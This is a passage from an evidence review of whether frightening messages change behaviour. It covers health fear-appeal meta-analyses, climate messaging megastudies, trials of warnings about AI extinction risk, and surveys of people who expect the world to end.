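| Recommended action | People in each comparison | Effect of fear, low efficacy | Effect of fear, high efficacy |
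|---|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking | 277 or 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Examine one's breasts for lumps | 55 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Use condoms | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Seek help for bulimia | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Take exercise | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

The first four rows look like Peters and colleagues' result, with fear having no effect or a slightly negative one when efficacy was low. Exercise is the exception. In the experiments on breast examination, condoms and bulimia, the low-efficacy group had read that the action was hard or might not work. In the exercise experiment, that group had read nothing about efficacy, and its members presumably already knew that exercise was possible and good for them. Most of these samples are tiny, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it would explain how both meta-analyses could be right about the messages they examined.

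The choice of outcome also affects the result. A person can sincerely intend to quit smoking and go on smoking, so a meta-analysis that counts intentions will tend to report more success than one that counts only behaviour. Peters and colleagues' rule of counting only behaviour is better suited to finding out whether fear makes people act, but it left them with six studies, too few to show whether their conclusion holds for different dangers or audiences.

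The dispute resumed in 2018, when Gerjo Kok, Peters and three colleagues published an article attacking "the false belief in fear appeals". According to Malouff's summary in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* (2018), they argued that no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Several critics replied that fear appeals do change behaviour. But by then hardly anyone on either side denied that fear works better on people who believe they can do something about the danger.

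### Telling people that the remedy works

The evidence conflicts on whether it is more important to convince people that they can act or that acting would help. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that self-efficacy, the belief that one can act, was especially important. The largest analysis to separate the two beliefs suggests that believing action would help matters more.

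Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, excluded studies that measured only attitudes. Across the remaining 158 comparisons, involving 19,736 people, the average effect of fear on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. This is close to the 2015 figure but hardly an independent confirmation, since Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses and most of the experiments were the same.

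Messages that said the recommended action would work had an average effect of 0.35, while messages that didn't mention whether it would work averaged 0.18. Telling people they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (an average of 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners to always say that the action works.

They also looked separately at messages that were discouraging, rather than just silent about the remedy. Even when a message cast doubt on the remedy, for instance by saying that people can catch HIV while using a condom, fear still had an average effect of 0.23. When a message said that the action was difficult, the effect was 0.09 and could have been zero. These figures come from only 17 and 10 comparisons respectively, but they count against the idea that a frightening message without hope generally backfires. Bigsby and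 Albarracín suspect that researchers may write their frightening messages more persuasively than the mild ones they compare them with. If so, the benefits of fear are somewhat smaller than they look throughout this literature.

They also separately analysed the experiments in which everyone saw a frightening message but the information about efficacy varied. Positive information had an effect of 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found. That is more than twice the effect of fear, but it overstates the benefit of efficacy information because some people in the comparison groups had read discouraging messages. Telling people only that the action would work had about as much effect as also telling them that they could do it.

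The finding about self-efficacy is less secure. Only one of the 84 papers varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, so Bigsby and Albarracín mostly had to compare different experiments. The actions recommended in those experiments also tended to be ones people know how to do, so telling people they can do them adds little. Self-efficacy might matter more for an unfamiliar or difficult action.

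Newer reviews still show a gap between what people say and what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions towards vaccination. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and adding a fear appeal to its flipchart about tetanus made no difference. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes*, a recent meta-analysis that is not limited to fear appeals, found that campaign messages raised young people's perception of the risks of vaping by about 0.25 standard deviations across six studies. Believing that vaping is risky is only the first step in Witte's model, and smokers who believe cigarettes are risky do not necessarily quit.

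### From lung cancer to nuclear war

Most of these experiments asked people to reduce a danger to themselves by doing something familiar, and measured the result almost immediately. About four-fifths of the samples in both large meta-analyses concerned health. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, roughly the same share were measured on the day people saw the message. Effects were no weaker in the 27 samples measured more than two weeks later. But an arms treaty may need years of public support, and appeals for repeated effort had half the effect of appeals for a single act.

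More than half the samples consisted of university students, and participants in an experiment have usually agreed to read or watch what the researchers give them. At home they can turn off the television, one of the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach described. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected their results to hold for real campaigns but acknowledged that this needed testing. They had too little information to examine whether the speaker matters, but suspected that a warning from a respected public body would persuade more people than one from a company with something to gain. Warnings about AI often come from people who work at AI companies, such as Hubinger.

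Fear may also work partly through experience. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues that emotions mostly teach people what to do next time and seldom cause behaviour directly. A driver who gets a fright when overtaking before a dangerous bend may decide never to do it again. People can also learn from a near miss with nuclear weapons, but few members of the public will have caused one or be able to prevent the next.

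It is also hard to warn truthfully of an unlikely catastrophe while stressing the audience's own risk, one of the features that made health messages effective. Health messages that stressed only the severity of a danger changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Those that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour. Someone warning of a 1% chance of human extinction can describe the worst possible harm and truthfully say that every listener is exposed to it, but can't truthfully say that it will probably happen.

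The messages in these data that come closest to warnings of civilisational risk are a small group about the environment and society. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that these had an average effect of 0.24 across 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín, who excluded studies that measured only attitudes, found 0.06 in 11 comparisons on such topics, against 0.55 for cancer. If 20 people in 100 would act without any message, an effect of 0.06 raises the number to 22, and 0.55 raises it to 40. With so few studies, the gap could have many causes, including the particular messages that researchers happened to test. One obvious possibility, under Witte's model, is that a woman who goes for cancer screening improves her own chances, whereas one person who drives less has almost no effect on the climate.

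The same problem applies to nuclear war and AI. Writing to a member of parliament is easy, so self-efficacy is not the main obstacle. People may doubt that one letter will make a catastrophe any less likely, and they are usually right. They might persist if they believed that a group acting together could reduce the danger, a belief known as collective efficacy. Neither of the large meta-analyses recorded whether messages tried to encourage that belief.

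## Does fear work when no one can remove the danger alone?

If the fear-appeal model is right, frightening messages should work less well for dangers that no one can reduce alone, because the audience will see little point in acting. This fits an early study of climate change from 2009, in which Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening images drew people's attention but left them feeling powerless.

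Researchers have since run much larger trials, first on climate change and more recently on AI. Alarming messages have often changed people's beliefs or what they say they will share. Their effects on behaviour are less consistent, and few trials have measured them.

### Gloom, sharing and trees

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They collected the ideas from specialists and randomly assigned each participant to one of them or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to make people feel bad. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy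 and carbon emissions on social media.

In the last task, participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The work was dull, but for each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted.

The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share the information by 12.1% (94% credible region 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other message did, and it worked even on people who doubted climate change. Other messages did best at raising belief and policy support, though only by 2.3 and 2.6 points on 100-point scales. But people who saw the gloomy message planted fewer trees than the control group.

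The gloomy message may have reduced tree planting because it took a long time to complete, rather than because it made people give up. Three other messages also appeared to reduce planting, and these four took the longest to complete. One of the three was an exercise in which people wrote a letter to a child about what they were doing for the climate, and it had raised policy support the most. If someone is willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey, a two-minute message leaves 18 minutes for the questions and the trees, while an eight-minute message leaves only 12. They may plant fewer trees after the longer message even if it had no effect on their mood.

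When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each message, some of the reductions remained, but five messages, not including the gloomy one, now appeared to increase tree planting. This adjustment is a poor substitute for giving everyone messages of equal length, because people partly choose how long to spend, and slow, careful readers may also plant more trees. There was also little room for improvement, because 53% of the control group finished all eight pages, and a message could have lowered these people's scores but not raised them. The trial is therefore weak evidence that gloom makes people passive, and it does not support the view that gloom makes them work harder.

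The gloomy message did not reduce policy support on average, but it did among people whose prior belief in climate change was roughly 65 or lower out of 100. The researchers had to estimate these prior beliefs statistically, so exactly who reacted badly is uncertain. People this doubtful were a minority in this trial, where average belief was about 86. When people dispute how likely a risk is, doubters could easily be most of the audience.

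### Writing to a politician

Most civilisational risks would require political action, and searching for numbers to plant trees is an odd substitute for that. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans, then asked them to do things that might influence other people or the government. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots.

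Many of the outcomes were promises or people's own reports of what they had done. Participants made promises easily. Even in the control group, 65% expressed some commitment to attending climate marches, while only 19% said they had signed a petition. If 65% of the public marched, the demonstrations would be the largest in history. Two outcomes were real acts that the researchers could check. Participants could write a letter to their political representative, which the researchers delivered, and they could donate money provided by the researchers to an environmental organisation.

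The most consistently successful message combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part. It told people that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, although many assume the figure is only 60%. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a campaign group, had helped advance climate policy through a major American law, and it asked people to remember or imagine making friends through climate action. The message raised an index of public advocacy (sharing a video, joining a newsletter and promising to talk about the climate or march) by 10 percentage points and an index of political advocacy by 6 points.

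No message relied on fear alone. The closest to doing so warned of stronger hurricanes, ruined food supplies and extreme heat, said that the poor, the old and children would suffer most, and then offered solutions. Goldwert and colleagues describe it as less effective than the leading message, which is true of the indices but not of every act. In the supplement, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu give the results for each outcome separately. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically distinguishable from the control group, and the percentages for letters are converted from odds ratios.

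| Message | Commitment to march (out of 100) | Wrote a letter | Donation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 38 | 41% | 4.8 |
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 46 | 43%* | 5.5 |
| Threat, injustice and solutions | 40* | 46% | 5.3 |
| Protecting the American way of life | 38* | 47% | 5.2 |
| Keeping America's nature pure | 44 | 43%* | 5.5 |
| Shared guilt for past emissions | 38* | 38% | 5.0* |

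The hopeful message had the largest effect on promises to march but no detectable effect on letters. The frightening message with solutions raised the share of people who wrote letters by about five percentage points (plausibly anywhere from one to eight), but had no clear effect on promises to march. Making Americans feel guilty about past emissions reduced letter writing.

This result deserves some caution. Goldwert and colleagues had planned to compare the indices, but treated the comparison of the two real acts as exploratory. With 17 messages and so many outcomes, a few differences will be due to chance. The letter count includes letters that did not argue for climate action, although the patriotic message still led when the researchers excluded them. The frightening message also included injustice and solutions, so nobody can say how much the fear contributed.

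The trial also isn't a clean comparison of fear with hope. One of the two or three most successful messages overall was about keeping America's nature pure. It showed burning sequoias and polluted air, and asked participants how disgusted they felt. It also raised donations and increased financial advocacy among Republicans, on whom most of the other messages had little effect.

As in the tree-planting trial, an exercise may have used up effort that people would otherwise have put into the task. Only about 37% of people who wrote a letter to a child about the future then wrote to a politician, perhaps because they had already written one letter. Adjusting for time did not change which messages did best on the indices, so this effect is unlikely to explain the main results.

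Goldwert and colleagues think the leading message worked mainly by making people believe their actions would matter. Follow-up experiments support this up to a point, since neither this sense of efficacy nor positive emotion worked as well alone as the two did together. The statistical analysis of the main trial is less convincing because participants rated their beliefs and feelings only after having the chance to act, and someone who has just donated money has a reason to say that donations help.

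The researchers invited everyone back two weeks later. About a quarter took part, and no message had a detectable effect by then. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest lasting effect, but there is no evidence that five minutes of reading changed anyone for long.

### A bad future that people could still prevent

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared frightening and hopeful versions of the same exercise. The researchers randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group that did nothing. In four of the exercises, people imagined and wrote about either a bad future that followed from a failure to deal with climate change or a good one that followed from action. They imagined it happening either to themselves or to a fictional character.

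Imagining oneself in a bad future raised intentions to act more than any other exercise, and also raised fear, anger and the sense of risk. Imagining a fictional character in a bad future raised intentions too, but neither of the versions with a good future clearly did. People intended to do more individually, such as driving less, and collectively, such as volunteering or contacting representatives.

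Participants were reporting intentions, and someone who has just spent several minutes describing their own ruined future may feel obliged to say they will drive less. The exercise also offered some hope, because it presented the disaster as preventable. Still, the trial counts against the idea that people need a cheerful picture of the future before they will consider acting.

Telling people which actions do the most good made them think those actions had more impact, but did not reliably make them intend to do more. This is in tension with Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that frightening messages work better when they say the remedy will work. One possible reason is that the danger is shared. Sinclair and colleagues asked how much an action would help if many people took it, and a person can believe that a million people eating less meat would help but doubt that the others will do it.

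People may also be poor judges of which messages will move them. Ganga Shreedhar of the London School of Economics (LSE) led a field trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that, according to LSE, reached over 350,000 Facebook users. People had said beforehand that they would prefer gentle, polite appeals. But according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the advertisements that drew the most engagement told people what to do in urgent terms and showed pictures of climate damage, such as floods. One strength of the trial is that people were using Facebook normally and had not agreed to study a message. However, people who click on an advertisement for a local group may not go to its meetings.

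### Changing minds about AI

Most tests of AI warnings have measured only whether the warnings make people think the danger is greater, which they generally do. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

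The surveys had no control group, so part of the rise may have come from asking people the same question twice with an obvious hint in between. The Observatory, which campaigns for more awareness of such risks, also reported that "awareness" rose in 40% of participants, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. This measure counts any move downwards as no effect, so even a message that did nothing would score above zero if some people changed their answers at random.

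At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk on why advanced AI might cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, though the choice of average matters a lot here.

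The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose more because of how the survey recorded answers. People chose a range, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so if the middle person moves up one range, it jumps from 50% to 70%, even if most other people's answers stay the same. The mean is a better guide to how much the audience's views changed.

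The audience was also unusual. About 180 people chose to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate before the event was 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Respondents to the Harvard survey were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured.

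Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern makes sense because an argument is more likely to change the mind of someone hearing it for the first time. The pattern suggests that results from first-time audiences will overstate the effect of a tenth or twentieth warning.

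In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or, in the control group, nothing about it. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and stressed efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceptions of risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group.

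The articles' effects on support differed by policy. All three raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article did slightly better than the others, though the differences could be due to chance. Its readers found it more credible and were more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. A campaign to stop a technology may depend on fear, though hope seems to help a campaign to regulate it.

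Both the frightening and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them, but Johanna did not measure whether anyone then acted. She tested only one article of each kind, so differences other than tone could explain the results. She also advises caution because she ran many comparisons without firm predictions.

### Does talk of extinction bring people out?

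Campaigners have been disappointed by how few people act on warnings about AI. Polls find widespread concern, but hardly anyone demonstrates. Nadel (2025) called this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal. Some researchers think the subject of extinction discourages people from acting.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs came top, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall.

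A ranking like this cannot show that warnings of extinction fail. Suppose three messages would persuade 30%, 29% and 28% of people to sign a petition. The third would tend to come last, but a campaign that used it would do almost as well as one that used the first. The study had no control group and did not ask anyone to act. It also tested only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

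Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction did poorly partly because people want to avoid thinking about death. The evidence for that is thin, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable sign that messages mentioning death backfire. Trippenbach and colleagues also propose that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which seems a stronger explanation. Fear does not seem to have been the problem, because in their study messages about jobs and children did better when they stressed the risk.

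In March 2026, Social Change Lab, the British research organisation that Nadel directs, ran a randomised trial that gave participants the chance to take a real action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the Lab measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

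A score of 14 gives extinction's position relative to the other harms. It does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that extinction was a seventh as persuasive as environmental harm. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether those who read about extinction signed less often than the rest. The British and American results differed on jobs, which came top in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, where no environmental theme was tested, but well below environmental harms in the other. In both studies, extinction was a weak theme compared with the alternatives.

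The essay adds an example from outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction, held its largest protest so far in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The townspeople also had an advantage that has little to do with how frightened they were, because they knew exactly what they wanted to stop and a few thousand of them acting together could stop it.

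### Why belief and effort come apart

A message that makes people more concerned may not make them do more. In the trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues, people who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees, whichever message they had seen, but the letter to a child raised policy support and appeared to reduce tree planting. Both findings can be true because people who have cared about the climate for years tend to support policies and also to make an effort, while a message that moves someone two or three points up a scale does not make them as willing to make that effort.

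Even specialists struggle to predict how the messages affect effort. In a linked study, academics predicted the messages' effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules did, such as assuming that no message would make any difference.

Raising one's estimate of a danger after reading an alarming article takes no effort, and a newcomer to the subject may have good reason to do it. Sharing takes very little effort, and alarming news is worth passing on, which may be why the gloomy climate message did so well at getting people to share it. But gloomy material does not always increase sharing. In the trial by Sinclair and colleagues, imagining oneself in a ruined future raised intentions to act but was not among the exercises that made people more willing to share news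 or petitions.

To support a policy, people need to believe that the danger is real and that the policy would work. Alarm helps only with the first belief, and may not even do that for people who doubt the danger to begin with. Getting people to make a substantial effort takes more, because those who believe both can still leave the work to others. The best evidence that a frightening message can overcome this comes from a trial by Goldwert and colleagues, in which an extra five people in every hundred wrote to their representative. But they had read about solutions as well as threats, and a few minutes later somebody offered to deliver their letter.

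## Does expecting the end make people give up?

The trials described so far gave people a few minutes of gloom, but many people have expected a catastrophe for years. Warnings would defeat their purpose if that expectation made people passive. Surveys suggest that it generally doesn't. People who think the end is near tend to support more drastic action, while those who hold back tend to believe that nothing humans do will change the outcome. But nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so inaction could be causing the belief rather than the other way round.

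### What is one person's effort worth?

A person's reason to act against a danger depends on how far acting would lower it, not on how high it is. Suppose that a million people, by campaigning together, could cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. If we divide the credit equally, each of them lowers the risk by:

0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000001

That is 1 in 100 million, which is almost nothing as a way of protecting one's own life. By the estimate that Slovic and colleagues used in the 1970s, a single car trip was nearly 30 times as likely to end in a death, so a campaigner who cared only about staying alive would do better not to drive to the meeting. But the campaigner lowers the risk for everybody else as well:

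0.00000001 × 8,300,000,000 = 83

Each campaigner therefore saves 83 lives in expectation. Dividing the credit equally is a simplification, since a petition may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size. Someone who can't tell whether their signature will be decisive can still use the average as a rough guide.

Each person's share of the reduction is the same whether the million people cut the risk from 2% to 1% or from 90% to 89%. The size of the risk matters only because it limits how much can be removed. If *p* is the risk when nobody acts, *f* the fraction of it that a joint effort would remove, and *n* the number of people who take part, each person's share is *p* × *f* ÷ *n*. In the example above, the risk could be 10%, with the campaign removing a tenth of it.

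Suppose an alarming documentary persuades someone that the risk is 50%. If they still think the campaign would remove a tenth of it, their share rises from 83 expected lives to 415. But if the documentary also convinces them that the campaign would remove only a hundredth, their share falls to about 42. They would then have half as much reason to act as before the documentary, despite being five times as worried and having made no mistake.

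People can fail to act for different reasons. A fatalist thinks that *f* is zero, so acting would be pointless however great the danger. A free rider may accept that the danger is real and the campaign would work, but leave it to the other 999,999, because taking part would barely affect their own chance of survival and they will benefit anyway. An apathetic person doesn't much care about the 83 lives. More alarm won't move the fatalist, who already believes in the danger. The free rider needs a reason to contribute, such as a law, a sense of duty or friends who are taking part.

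### Americans who expect the world to end

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues, reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main survey of 1,409 Americans. The main survey included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that, overall, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

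The researchers wanted a religiously varied sample, so the 28.9% may not hold for the whole country. It isn't out of line with other polls, though. Pew Research Center (2022) found that about four in ten American adults believed humanity was living in the end times. Billet told the German broadcaster DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people use the phrase to mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some a transformation that may lead to a utopia. Only some of the 28.9% can therefore be expecting a civilisational risk as defined here.

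Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team measured five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence one personally has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic (such as a debt crisis), environmental, geopolitical (such as nuclear war), societal (such as a pandemic) or technological (such as AI). Participants rated how serious the risk was, how much harm from it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action to prevent it. Felton lists these actions as spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

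People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more serious and were more willing to support extreme action, while those who expected a divine force to bring it about were less willing. People who felt more personal control also tended to give more support to dramatic government and economic measures, according to *Apocalypse now?*, the University of California, Irvine's announcement of the study.

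These results fit the simple model fairly well. Believing that the end is near resembles a high *p*, and believing that God has settled the matter resembles an *f* of zero. Someone can hold the first belief without the second, so expecting doom is not the same as fatalism.

People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported extreme action more. The researchers found this second result puzzling, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). The list of actions may partly explain it. Someone who looks forward to a better world after this one collapses might be glad to overthrow the social order, whether or not that helped with the debt crisis.

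That list also limits what the survey can show about warnings. Few people who warn of nuclear war or AI want martial law. Agreeing with it in a questionnaire also takes little effort, and someone who wants the government to do something drastic may still never write to a politician.

The survey also can't show what causes what. Billet's team checked that neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism did not explain the pattern. But people may believe the end is near because they are already alarmed about pandemics or AI. And someone who thinks society is rotten may both expect it to collapse and want to replace it.

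Billet's survey gives little support to his claim, in the university's announcement, that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. Younger people were generally more likely to expect the end, and people who thought the end was near were keener on action.

### Looking after one's own

An older survey gives a gloomier impression. For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015), Randle and Eckersley questioned 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. They found that 24% thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would be wiped out within 100 years, and 54% thought the same about "our existing way of life". The average estimate for extinction was about 25%, far above the AI experts' median of 3% by 2100, although the survey question covered every possible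 cause.

Eckersley had earlier proposed that people respond to such fears in three ways: nihilism (a loss of belief in any social or moral order), fundamentalism (a retreat into certainty) and activism (an effort to transform society). The survey had a strong and a weak statement for each response, and people could agree with as many statements as they liked.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed, among people who put the extinction risk below 50% | Agreed, among people who put it at 50% or more |
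|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love (strong nihilism) | 44% | 60% |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future (weak nihilism) | 32% | 38% |
| We are facing a final conflict between good and evil (strong fundamentalism) | 29% | 58% |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings (weak fundamentalism) | 31% | 47% |
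| We need to transform our worldview and way of life (strong activism) | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement (weak activism) | 69% | 65% |

People who thought extinction likely were more inclined to nihilism and much more inclined to fundamentalism. They were no more or less inclined to activism, since neither of the last two differences was statistically significant.

The wording of the statements accounts for some of the gap, which makes it weaker evidence that fear of extinction causes people to withdraw. The strong nihilist statement begins with the claim that the world's future looks grim. Anyone who expects extinction will agree with that half, and may then tick "agree" without having abandoned the rest of humanity. Hardly anyone objects to a better world, so most people agreed with the activist statements whatever they thought about the risk, and there was little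 room for worried people to agree more.

The two attitudes also overlap. Among those who thought extinction likely, 60% agreed with the strong nihilist statement and 77% with the strong activist one, so at least 37% must have agreed with both. A parent can consistently think that society needs to change completely and still put their spare time into their own children, because one person's effort makes an obvious difference there. People who expect the end may likewise want somebody else to take drastic action while they look after their families. This looks more like free riding than fatalism, and it would also reconcile this survey with Billet's.

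### Believing that nothing can stop it

The clearest evidence that people give up concerns dangers they think are unstoppable, not just very large. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to say they had changed their behaviour and would pay to address it, while those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to say either.

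This is what the model predicts, with danger raising *p* and fatalism lowering *f*. But "unstoppable" is ambiguous. Someone who thinks the climate is warming for natural reasons may call the warming unstoppable without despairing, because they see no reason to worry about it. The belief is also convenient for anyone who doesn't want to pay higher taxes or give up flying, so some people may have decided against the effort first and adopted the belief afterwards as a reason.

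Fatalism about climate change is also harder to justify than it sounds. The damage grows with the amount of warming, so a country that has missed one target can still avoid some of it. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, but its probability can still be higher or lower. The fatalist has to believe that nobody can lower the risk at all, which is a much stronger claim than that disaster is likely.

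Researchers could test whether fatalism causes inaction by telling a randomly chosen group that it is too late to prevent disaster, then comparing what they do with what others do. Few have done so. The closest experiments mostly test gloomy messages about what will happen if people fail to act, which imply that acting would help.

In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, some participants read "doom-and-gloom" arguments about the consequences of inaction on the environment, while others read neutral information. They could then choose to sort pictures, a chore that tested their willingness to make an effort for the environment. The gloomy arguments did not make people more likely to take part, and when the researchers pooled all their studies, the arguments slightly reduced participation. Vlasceanu and colleagues found a similar result for tree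 planting with a different gloomy message. Neither message increased effort, though these results don't show that readers had lost hope.

Alarming headlines may also put people off by seeming manipulative. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) asked 521 British adults to scroll through an imitation social media feed containing ordinary and extreme climate headlines. Half first watched a short video about emotional manipulation in the news, with examples such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". The others watched a video about drawing. Even the drawing group rated the extreme headlines as more manipulative than the ordinary ones, at 4.4 compared with 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

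People who found the extreme headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment. Each extra point on the manipulation scale was associated with intentions 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues see this as a reason to reconsider using messages of doom to mobilise people.

Their own experiment suggests that feeling manipulated doesn't reduce people's intentions to act. The video about manipulation raised the extreme headlines' average manipulativeness rating from 4.40 to 5.34. If feeling manipulated reduced intentions, the extra 0.94 points should have lowered them by about 0.12. Intentions were marginally higher in that group, at 3.32 compared with 3.28, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Politics is a more likely explanation for the correlation. Right-leaning participants found all the climate headlines more manipulative, and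 people on the right also tend to be less willing to act on climate change. Since everybody saw the same mixture of headlines, the experiment also can't show how the extreme ones affected anyone's intentions.

### Denying the danger

People who find a warning unbearable can decide that it is false instead of becoming fatalists. This brings *p* down to zero and relieves them of any need to act. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that this is most tempting for people who believe that the world is basically just and orderly. Climate change threatens that belief because it will harm children who did nothing to cause it, so these people may doubt the science rather than accept that the world is so unfair.

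In the first of two experiments, 97 students each read one of two versions of an article about global warming. Both described dire consequences, but only one went on to offer solutions. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the version without solutions increased scepticism about climate change and the version with solutions reduced it. Students with a weak belief in a just world showed no such pattern.

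The second experiment tried to change the belief. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest got sentences saying that justice often doesn't prevail. Feinberg and Willer reported that the results again supported their explanation.

The idea became influential, but the experiments had only 97 and 45 participants, very few for this purpose. The first compared the effect of two articles on two kinds of student, so each group had only about two dozen people. Unscrambling a few sentences is also a weak way to change somebody's view of the world. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Feinberg and Willer, with two colleagues, called their original studies underpowered (too small to detect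 the effect reliably) and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people. Until a test of that size confirms the effect, the 2011 results are only a reason to suspect that it exists.

The theory might explain why the gloomy message in Vlasceanu and colleagues' trial lowered policy support among doubters, but not why it made them more willing to share information. The trial did not measure belief in a just world, so the doubters may have reacted badly for another reason, such as disliking the people they associate with such messages.

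### Are anxious people more active?

Leite, Lopes and Pereira (2023) surveyed people in Portugal for *Pro-Environmental Behavior and Climate Change Anxiety, Perception, Hope, and Despair* and found that those who were more anxious about climate change reported more environmentally friendly behaviour. Anxiety explained more of the differences in behaviour than hope, despair or beliefs about the climate did.

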